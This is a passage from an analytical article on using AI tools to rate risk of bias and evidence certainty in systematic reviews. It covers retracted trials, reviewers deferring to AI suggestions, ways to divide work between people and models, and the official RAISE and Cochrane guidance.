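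### What strict errors cost

Now suppose all ten trials are sound and the drug works, with a log risk ratio of −0.15 in each. The pooled risk ratio is 0.86 (0.76–0.97). If a strict appraiser discards four of the trials, the estimate stays at 0.86, but the interval widens to 0.73–1.01. Reviewers can no longer rule out that the drug has no effect, and patients may miss out on a treatment that works.

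Core GRADE reduces this loss because reviewers compare the results of the high-risk and low-risk trials before deciding whether to discard the high-risk ones. Here the two groups agree, so the reviewers pool all ten trials and lose no data. Strict errors are therefore easier to correct than lenient ones, because a flawed trial in the low-risk group distorts the results that reviewers use as their benchmark.

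This protection stops once trials rated high risk carry too much of the weight, and an overly strict appraisal can then return flawed trials to the pooled estimate. In the first example, suppose the appraiser rates all four flawed trials high risk, but also two of the sound ones. The trials rated high risk then carry 60% of the weight. A team that uses the 55% threshold would pool everything, report a risk ratio of 0.85, and lower the certainty to moderate, which still permits a strong recommendation. A team that uses the 65% threshold would compare the groups, find a difference (p = 0.04), and report the correct risk ratio of 1.00.

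### Retracted trials in 3,902 meta-analyses

The best evidence on how bad trials affect real reviews comes from the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found 1,330 retracted randomised trials, and reviewers had pooled 312 of them in 847 systematic reviews. They reproduced 3,902 of the original meta-analyses exactly, then repeated each without the retracted trials.

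| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8–10.1) |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2–17.9) |
| Both | 3.9% (2.5–5.2) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5–17.9) |

These percentages account for trials and reviews that appear more than once. The typical affected meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies. Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable. In 5% of all affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted.

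Some of these changes would have happened whichever trial the researchers had removed, because a small meta-analysis can change when it loses any of its studies. Journals had retracted some of the trials for reasons unrelated to their data, which allows a partial check. Removing those trials changed the direction in 8.0% of meta-analyses, compared with 8.5% for trials with data problems. The 8.0% may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same figures and intervals for a different subgroup. But the true rate can't be very different, because trials with data problems account for 74% of the meta-analyses and their rate is almost the same as the overall 8.4%. False data therefore may not explain much of the 8.4%. A better check would be to remove a sound trial of the same size from each meta-analysis and count how often the result changed.

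Xu and colleagues also found that 157 guideline documents drew on the 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials substantially changed a result. The recommendations in those guidelines were not necessarily wrong. In a review of drugs for nausea after surgery, nausea was 36% more common with droperidol than with granisetron across 19 trials, but slightly less common in the three that remained after the retractions. The guideline that cited this review didn't use that result. But a Canadian infertility guideline advised against a class of drugs partly because of a review in which one retracted trial had reversed a result, though that result concerned the number of egg follicles, not pregnancies. The count of 157 leaves out guidelines in other languages and those that cited the retracted trials directly.

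VITALITY is not direct evidence about AI, because people appraised the trials. Most of the reviews also came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers had no retraction notice to find. But the study gives a rough idea of how often a review's result depends on trials that should have been excluded. If a model let through flawed trials that carried about as much weight in the analyses, a similar share of results might change. However, poor blinding usually distorts a result less than fabrication does, and a reviewer who correctly rated a poorly blinded trial might have kept it in the analysis anyway.

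### Ivermectin and other COVID-19 drugs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several systematic reviews concluded that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, reduced deaths. According to the *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, those reviews included trials that appear to have been partly or wholly fabricated. The data file for one trial contained repeating blocks of patients. Without the suspect trials, the clear benefit disappeared.

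The four prevention trials in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* show a similar pattern. One possibly fraudulent trial and two at high risk of bias reported 80% to 87% fewer infections. In the only trial with a better rating, "some concerns", people on ivermectin had slightly more confirmed infections than those on vitamin C, though fewer with symptoms. A lenient appraiser who rated the two high-risk trials one category better would have made the drug look far better supported.

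The Cochrane review of ivermectin dealt with the problem by screening trials before assessing their risk of bias. The review team developed the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA), which has much the same purpose as INSPECT-SR. The RIA checks, in order, for retraction, registration before the trial began, ethical approval, and plausible authorship, methods and results. The screening removed more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the remaining trials showed no clear effect of ivermectin on deaths.

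For deaths, the review's conclusions shifted less than Mo and colleagues suggest when they call this a material shift. The 2021 version of the Cochrane review had pooled only two trials and found a risk ratio of 0.60 with an interval from 0.14 to 2.51, which was already compatible with a large reduction or a large increase in deaths. The contrast is bigger with less selective reviews. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026) re-ran one that had pooled 12 trials and found half as many deaths with ivermectin (risk ratio 0.50, interval 0.28 to 0.88). Only one of the 12 trials passed the screening, and its interval ran from 0.01 to 8.05.

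Most of the trials the Cochrane team removed had failed because nobody registered them in advance. That breaks the rules for research on people, but it doesn't show the data are false. Weibel and colleagues applied the same screening to 206 studies of COVID-19 drugs from 23 reviews, and only 57 passed. Of the 59 they excluded, 51 were registered late or not at all, and journals had retracted the other eight. Another 79 were awaiting information, mostly about ethical approval, and the remaining 11 were not randomised trials.

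Researchers could re-run the main meta-analysis for 20 reviews. The typical meta-analysis shrank from seven trials to two. The interpretation stayed the same in 11 reviews and changed in nine, usually because the interval widened or no trials were left. Few results changed direction. The most striking exception was a review of blood thinners that had counted observational studies as trials. Its apparent 37% reduction in the odds of death disappeared when only one properly randomised study remained. Some benefits remained, including those of drugs that block interleukin-6, an immune signal, for which the risk ratio went from 0.88 in 16 trials to 0.84 in four.

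This is probably the best real example of the downside of strictness, because many of the trials that failed may have been sound. The team sent 165 queries to trial authors and received only 35 replies, but those replies cleared 28 trials. Software could compare registration dates across thousands of trials in minutes, so an automated version would remove trials much faster than anyone could write to their authors.

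The results also show that accurate risk-of-bias ratings would not have solved the ivermectin problem. Across 150 trials with published ratings, 23% of those that passed the screening and 21% of those that failed were rated at high risk of bias.

### One model in many reviews

When many review teams use the same model, they share its errors, a situation researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

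However, the varied errors of human teams only partly average out. In the ten-trial example, a lenient team that passes all four flawed trials gets a log risk ratio of −0.16, and a strict team that drops them along with three sound ones gets 0, with a wide interval. The average is −0.08, a risk ratio of 0.92, when the true ratio is 1. Mixing the teams halves the error but doesn't remove it, because flawed trials tend to exaggerate benefits and dropping sound trials doesn't push the result the other way. A consistently lenient model would be worse than the mixture, and a consistently strict one would be more accurate on average but less precise.

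Review teams that share a model tend to make the same errors, but the expected number of wrong reviews doesn't increase. Suppose five reviews cover the same question and each has a 30% chance of wrongly passing the flawed trials. On average, 1.5 reviews will be wrong, whether the teams make independent errors or all rely on one model. With independent errors, at least three reviews are wrong only 16% of the time, and the five disagree 83% of the time, which would prompt a guideline panel to look for the reason. With one model that always gives the same answer, all five are wrong 30% of the time, and they never disagree. If each review covers a different question, the panel has no disagreement to notice in either case, so independence offers much less protection.

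We don't yet know how far models share errors when they rate risk of bias, but research on forecasting gives some idea. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model, which made ten runs about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Switching to another company's model may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters, including people, are wrong in the same direction. The correlation of 0.21 mentioned earlier, between ten models that judged the same material, comes from a task closer to appraisal.

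Human errors aren't fully independent either. Reviewers learn from the same handbook, and if review authors have an incentive to rate trials leniently, as Gandhi and colleagues suspect, that bias doesn't average out. But a shared error can be fixed everywhere at once. Someone who finds that a model misjudges missing data can correct the prompt and re-run every review that used it. Human reviews are seldom corrected this way. Mo and colleagues cite research in which only 5% of the affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

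### When software rates the certainty too

Software can also do the GRADE step, and it does this well when people supply the risk-of-bias ratings. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, wrote decision rules that took each trial's risk-of-bias rating as given. Across 374 treatment comparisons, the rules matched the reviewers' overall rating in 100% of those with one study and 96% of those with more. The reviewers saw the suggested rating before they decided, which probably raised the agreement. Even so, errors are more likely to come from the risk-of-bias ratings than from the rules, which will carry a lenient rating through to the final certainty as readily as a correct one.

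Agreement was much lower for URSE, a tool that *Toward automating GRADE classification* (Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues, 2025) tested on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE matched the human certainty rating 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. It was 97% accurate on the number of participants, 98% on the quality of the review's methods and 90% on inconsistency, but only 73% on risk of bias. If errors in the four parts were independent, it would rate all four correctly 62% of the time, close to the observed agreement. With perfect risk-of-bias ratings, that figure would be 86%, so risk of bias seems to account for most of the tool's errors.

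The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is building an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version based on decision rules, which the group is still evaluating before it seeks formal approval. The developers plan to add generative AI later and want people to oversee the ratings.

Newer systems automate the whole chain. *MetaRigor* (2026) describes one that rates trials with RoB 2, pools them, and then has a model propose where to lower the certainty of the evidence. If the model misses a trial's flaws at the first step, it is unlikely to lower the certainty because of them at the last. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's pooled effects were close to those of expert meta-analyses. This is good evidence that the system can find studies and extract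 numbers, but weak evidence about its risk-of-bias ratings, since it could pool the same trials as the experts and still misjudge them. *meta-pipe* (2026) compares six tools for automating reviews. Only two used AI to rate risk of bias, and only meta-pipe itself also covered GRADE. Its developers were still testing it against Cochrane reviews.

No published study appears to have taken a finished review, replaced the human risk-of-bias ratings with a model's, and re-run the meta-analysis or the GRADE rating. Most existing tests lack the data for this. Rose et al. and Gandhi et al., for example, took only one trial from each review, so neither team has a complete set of ratings for any review. The data from Nyrhi et al. are more promising because they cover many trials from each of a few reviews. A useful experiment would concentrate on reviews where the low-risk and high-risk trials have different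 results, because those are where a wrong rating can change the conclusion.

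## Reviewers working with AI ratings, and the official guidance

Most researchers who have tested AI ratings recommend that a person check them. Checking protects a review only if the person notices the model's mistakes.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022). Between February 2018 and May 2020, teams working on real reviews rated trials in Covidence, an online platform for systematic reviews. For each trial, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer, the 2016 program for RoB 1, had already filled in, and the other received a blank form. Neither knew which form they would get until they started.

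Fifteen teams joined and seven finished, with 145 trials between them. Reviewers who started from RobotReviewer's ratings were accurate 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for those who started from a blank form. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 9.3 points worse with RobotReviewer to 6.5 points better, and the researchers counted accuracy with the program as no worse. The program saved an average of 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

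The accuracy result is encouraging because RobotReviewer does much worse alone. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* cites an average agreement of 65% between the program and people, compared with 79% between people. If the program did about as well in the Covidence trial, the reviewers who received its ratings must have corrected more than two-thirds of its mistakes.

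There are two reasons for caution. First, the usual reference in a live review is the pair's final consensus. If the researchers used it, the reference could include RobotReviewer's mistakes, because one member of every pair had seen its ratings. Second, some of the researchers probably had a stake in the result. *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, by Arno, Elliott and colleagues, appears to be an early plan for the trial, and it lists a Covidence employee and two of RobotReviewer's developers among its authors.

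### How often reviewers keep the AI's rating

In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) counted how often people changed RobotReviewer's suggestions. They asked 41 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, to rate four trial reports each on randomisation and blinding. For two of the four, chosen at random, the volunteers started from the program's ratings and highlighted passages. The volunteers changed 27 of the 328 suggested ratings. After adjusting for differences between people, the researchers found that the suggestions cut rating time by 25%.

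The developers of RobotReviewer, who ran this study, argue that the volunteers were not just clicking "accept". The volunteers still spent more than 12 minutes on each article and edited the highlighted text in over a third of cases. But the study checked the ratings only by whether the volunteers kept them, so it can't show whether the ratings they kept were right.

The volunteers kept 92% of the program's ratings, which is suspiciously high. Two people who rate the same trial independently agree about 79% of the time, so even if the program were as good as a person, reviewers who ignored its suggestions should have agreed with them no more often than that. If the program was right only 65% of the time, the volunteers must have left at least 27% of all ratings wrong. The articles came from Cochrane reviews, as did the program's training data, so its suggestions may have been better than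 usual and some of the extra agreement may have been deserved.

Reviewers deferred less, if at all, in a study of two live reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) compared the reviewers' own ratings of 26 trials with RobotReviewer's ratings and with the final consensus. The reviewers, who were told to read the program's ratings, agreed with them in 133 of 160 comparisons (83%) and with the consensus in 130 (81%). Agreement with the program was slightly easier to reach because it used two categories and the people used three.

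In 8 of the 160 comparisons, the program rated a question low risk but the consensus was "unclear" or "high". Such lenient errors were rare, but this count misses the ones that matter most here, because any lenient rating that both reviewers accepted became the consensus. Experienced reviewers and newcomers both typically changed one of the program's four ratings per trial, so experience made no clear difference.

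Reviewers also seem to misjudge how often they overrule the program. They had sometimes rejected most of a colleague's ratings for a trial but never most of RobotReviewer's, yet several agreed with one reviewer that when RobotReviewer was wrong, it was "really off".

#### ROBOTO2

Reviewers reject far more suggestions from a language model that makes more obvious mistakes. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that finds the three passages in a trial report most relevant to each RoB 2 signalling question and has a model suggest an answer with a reason. The reviewer can change anything, and ordinary software then applies the RoB 2 algorithm. In early 2024, two experts used the tool with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to rate 276 trials in children.

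The experts kept 57.6% of the model's answers and 71.3% of its reasons. They rejected about half of its answers on randomisation and on selective reporting, and about a third on missing data. Some of these changes may have been as small as "yes" to "probably yes", which the algorithm treats alike, but others changed the ratings, since the model's answers alone would have put 101 of the trials at high risk and the experts put 47 there.

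So the experts corrected a strict model, which is weak evidence about whether they would have corrected a lenient one. Experts also rated another 245 trials from the same pool without AI, and the published totals imply that they put 109 of those (44%) at high risk, compared with 17% with the tool. Different people did most of the unaided ratings, and the trials may have differed too, so the gap may have nothing to do with the AI. But reviewers who mainly read three selected passages might also miss flaws described elsewhere in the article.

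Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the experts, and leave measuring this effect to later research. To measure it, a researcher could replace some of the model's ratings with wrong ones, half too lenient and half too strict, and count how many each reviewer corrects. A second group would rate the same trials without suggestions. None of the studies above did this.

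They also used RobotReviewer or GPT-3.5, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its explanations for them are more convincing. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 ratings may also read the next one less carefully.

### Ways to divide the work

The number of lenient errors that remain also depends on who reads which trials. Suppose a very large review includes 100 flawed trials. Each person who reads them misses 20, and the model misses 50, about the share that several models missed in the tests described earlier. Suppose also, generously, that whenever two raters disagree, they discuss the trial and settle on the right rating.

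The table gives the number of flawed trials that end up with too low a rating. In the first column of numbers, everyone's errors are independent. In the second, the errors overlap as much as possible, so both people and the model miss the same 20 trials, and the model misses another 30.

| Arrangement | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if errors overlap | Lenient errors that still pass |
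|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, no AI | 4 | 20 | Those both people make |
| One person, with AI as second rater | 10 | 20 | Those the person and the model both make |
| Two people, then AI as a check | 2 | 20 | Those all three make |
| AI sorts, and two people read only the trials it flags | 52 | 50 | All of the model's, plus any that both people make on flagged trials |
| AI sorts, and two people read only the trials it passes | 2 | 20 | Those all three make |
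| AI alone | 50 | 50 | All of the model's |

Replacing one of two reviewers with the model raises the number of misses from 4 to 10 if errors are independent, but adds none if the two people would have made the same mistakes. Real teams fall somewhere between these cases. Jardim and colleagues suggest that RobotReviewer could eventually serve as one of the two raters, but their reviewers wanted to keep both people and add the program because they valued the discussion between two colleagues. This arrangement is the safest in the table but saves the least work.

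Sorting can be nearly the safest arrangement or the worst, depending on which trials people read. If they read only the trials the model flagged, they can only remove flags, and nobody reads the 50 flawed trials that the model passed. If they instead read the trials the model rated low risk, they catch most of its lenient errors. The model's strict errors then go unchecked, so the review may lose sound trials, but strict errors are usually easier to recover from.

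Some review teams have one person check the AI's ratings. For *Post-stroke fatigue*, a scoping review, one reviewer checked and revised RobotReviewer's ratings and added a rating for selective reporting. This is a weaker check than using AI as a second rater, because a reviewer who starts from the program's answer is less likely to disagree with it than one who rates the trial first.

Using AI ratings without human reviewers makes more sense when nobody will act on the rating of any single trial. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* used RobotReviewer to track how trials changed between 1966 and 2018, a task too large for people to do by hand. Random errors largely cancel out at that scale, but consistent ones don't. RobotReviewer rates trials by their wording, so some of the apparent improvement could come from researchers describing their methods better.

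#### Errors that the person and the model share

Teams can save time by sending a trial to a second person only when the first person and the model disagree. If their errors are independent, the first person and the model disagree on 50 of the 100 flawed trials. The second person settles those correctly, but the team misses the 10 that both got wrong. If their errors overlap, they disagree on only 30, and the team misses 20. Overlapping errors look better to the team because agreement on the flawed trials is 70% instead of 50% and the second person has less to do, but the team misses twice as many flawed trials.

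A reviewer who defers to the model creates the same problem. If errors are independent, the model passes 40 flawed trials that the first person would catch alone. If that person sees the model's rating first and goes along with it on 10 of those trials, the number missed by both rises from 10 to 20. Reviewers can avoid this by recording their own rating before they look at the model's, although they then save no reading time.

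Comparing several models has the same limit. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, the researchers who ran the 2023 test with the McMaster tool reported that they could find and correct nearly all errors by checking the models' reasons and comparing their ratings. But three experts had already rated those trials, so the researchers could tell where the errors were. In a new review, if both models pass a flawed trial, nothing prompts reviewers to check the models' reasons.

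A team can find shared errors only by rereading some of the trials on which everyone agreed. If it checks 29 of its agreed low-risk ratings at random and finds no mistake, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such ratings are wrong, by the arithmetic used earlier for miss rates. Most reviews have too few trials for this, but an organisation that produces many reviews could pool its checks.

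#### Using disagreements to find unclear questions

Disagreements between AI and human raters are also useful for improving checklist questions. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used GRoLTS, a 21-item checklist for reports of studies that group people by how they change over time. Five models, including GPT-5 mini, applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already rated. The models almost always matched the experts on some items, but only about 10% of the time on the worst.

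The models often gave full credit for partial reporting. One item asked whether the article included a plot for each statistical model the researchers had tried. The models tended to answer yes if they found any plot, while the experts required all of them. Van der Kuil and colleagues split some items into separate ones for partial and complete reporting, reworded others, and dropped four. Agreement with the experts then rose from a kappa of 0.31–0.52, depending on the model, to 0.42–0.73.

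Part of that rise comes from removing the hardest items, as with the simpler risk-of-bias tool ROBUST-RCT. The researchers also reused the experts' old answers and matched them to the new items, so the study doesn't show that people agree more with one another under the new wording. Still, the method needs few resources, and RoB 2 teams could use it. A team could run a model on a few trials, see which signalling questions cause the most disagreement, and write its own rules for those questions before it starts.

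The study also gives a reason to be careful about using models to sort studies, because a model can answer more items correctly and still get worse at picking out the weakest studies. With the new checklist, GPT-5 mini's kappa on the post-traumatic stress studies rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the studies by total score and the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

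### What the official guidance requires

Two connected documents set the rules for most reviewers who want to use AI. The broader one is RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), which has more than 30 authors from organisations around the world. They posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it in summer 2025 into three papers, which cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the authors have since updated the papers twice and submitted them to a journal. The programme for the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), part of work on new US standards for systematic reviews, lists a session by Thomas and Hair on the updated guidance for April 23.

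The other document is a joint position statement from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that publish reviews on health, social policy and the environment. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) published it in the organisations' journals as *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. It applies RAISE to people who write reviews for these organisations. Flemyng restated its main expectations in June 2026.

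Under the statement, review authors are responsible for everything in their review, including the decision to use AI and any resulting errors. They may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and a person must oversee the AI. Developers should publish how their tools work, how they tested them and where the tools fall short, but the review authors remain responsible.

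Under the statement, authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as a risk-of-bias or GRADE rating. They should give the tool's name, version and date of use, say what they used it for, and explain why they think it is good enough. They should also report the tool's limitations and any interest they have in it, and share prompts and outputs where practical. They don't normally have to report AI that only corrects spelling or grammar. They should include the plan to use AI in the protocol, before the review begins.

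Under RAISE, a final check of an AI tool's quality ratings is not enough. Thomas and Hair distinguish verification, in which a person confirms that a particular output is correct, from validation, in which the review authors show that the tool performs well enough for their review. Verification is sufficient for tasks like drafting text, but quality assessment, including risk of bias, requires validation within the review itself. The review authors then decide whether to use the tool, use it with extra safeguards, or not use it.

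Neither the joint statement nor Thomas and Hair's document sets an error limit for risk of bias. Under the joint statement, review authors should consider how much error is acceptable in their review, while Thomas and Hair leave open what performance is acceptable. In June 2025, Flemyng surveyed people who work on reviews to help set benchmarks, including for risk of bias (*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, 2025). Cochrane's CESAR study is unlikely to provide a limit soon, because Cochrane gave preference to tools that both screen studies and extract data.

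Without a limit, it is hard to say what counts as validation. Most reviews don't contain the 29 high-risk trials needed to show that a model misses fewer than 10% of them. A small pilot can reveal that a model is terrible but not that it is safe. Most teams will therefore have to rely on tests from other reviews, where results vary widely. The joint statement also lets authors cite a similar review that used the same tool with good justification. That is reasonable if the earlier team tested the tool properly, but later reviews could repeatedly cite a weak test.

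"Human oversight" is similarly open to interpretation. This rules out using AI alone, and Thomas and Hair call AI "a companion, not a replacement". But the requirement doesn't specify whether reviewers should rate a trial before seeing the model's answer, or which trials they should read. A team that read only the flagged trials could claim human oversight, although in the example above it would miss about half of the flawed trials.

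### A published review that used GPT-4o

*Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, published in July 2026, compares GPT-4o's risk-of-bias answers with the consensus of two human reviewers. The reviewers rated 10 trials of drugs for osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. GPT-4o separately answered the same RoB 2 questions using the full articles. The team adapted RoB 2 for trials that had no control group, and published its prompts.

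The weighted kappa was 0.78, well above the researchers' threshold, but the disagreements showed that GPT-4o was too lenient in two ways. It often answered "yes" to questions about randomisation because an article described the study as a randomised trial or came from a well-known hospital, even when the article didn't explain how treatment assignments were concealed. It also rated measurement as low risk whenever a trial had an objective outcome, such as a laboratory test, even if other outcomes were subjective and the assessors knew who had received which treatment.

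Anyone who looked only at kappa would have missed both habits. The human ratings, as reported, also break RoB 2's rules, because the article describes four trials as low risk in every domain and five as high risk, but lists all ten as having "some concerns" overall. The researchers did not test whether GPT-4o's ratings would have changed the review's conclusions. Those ratings probably would have made little difference, because the main analysis pooled trials whatever their rating, and the team did not use GRADE.
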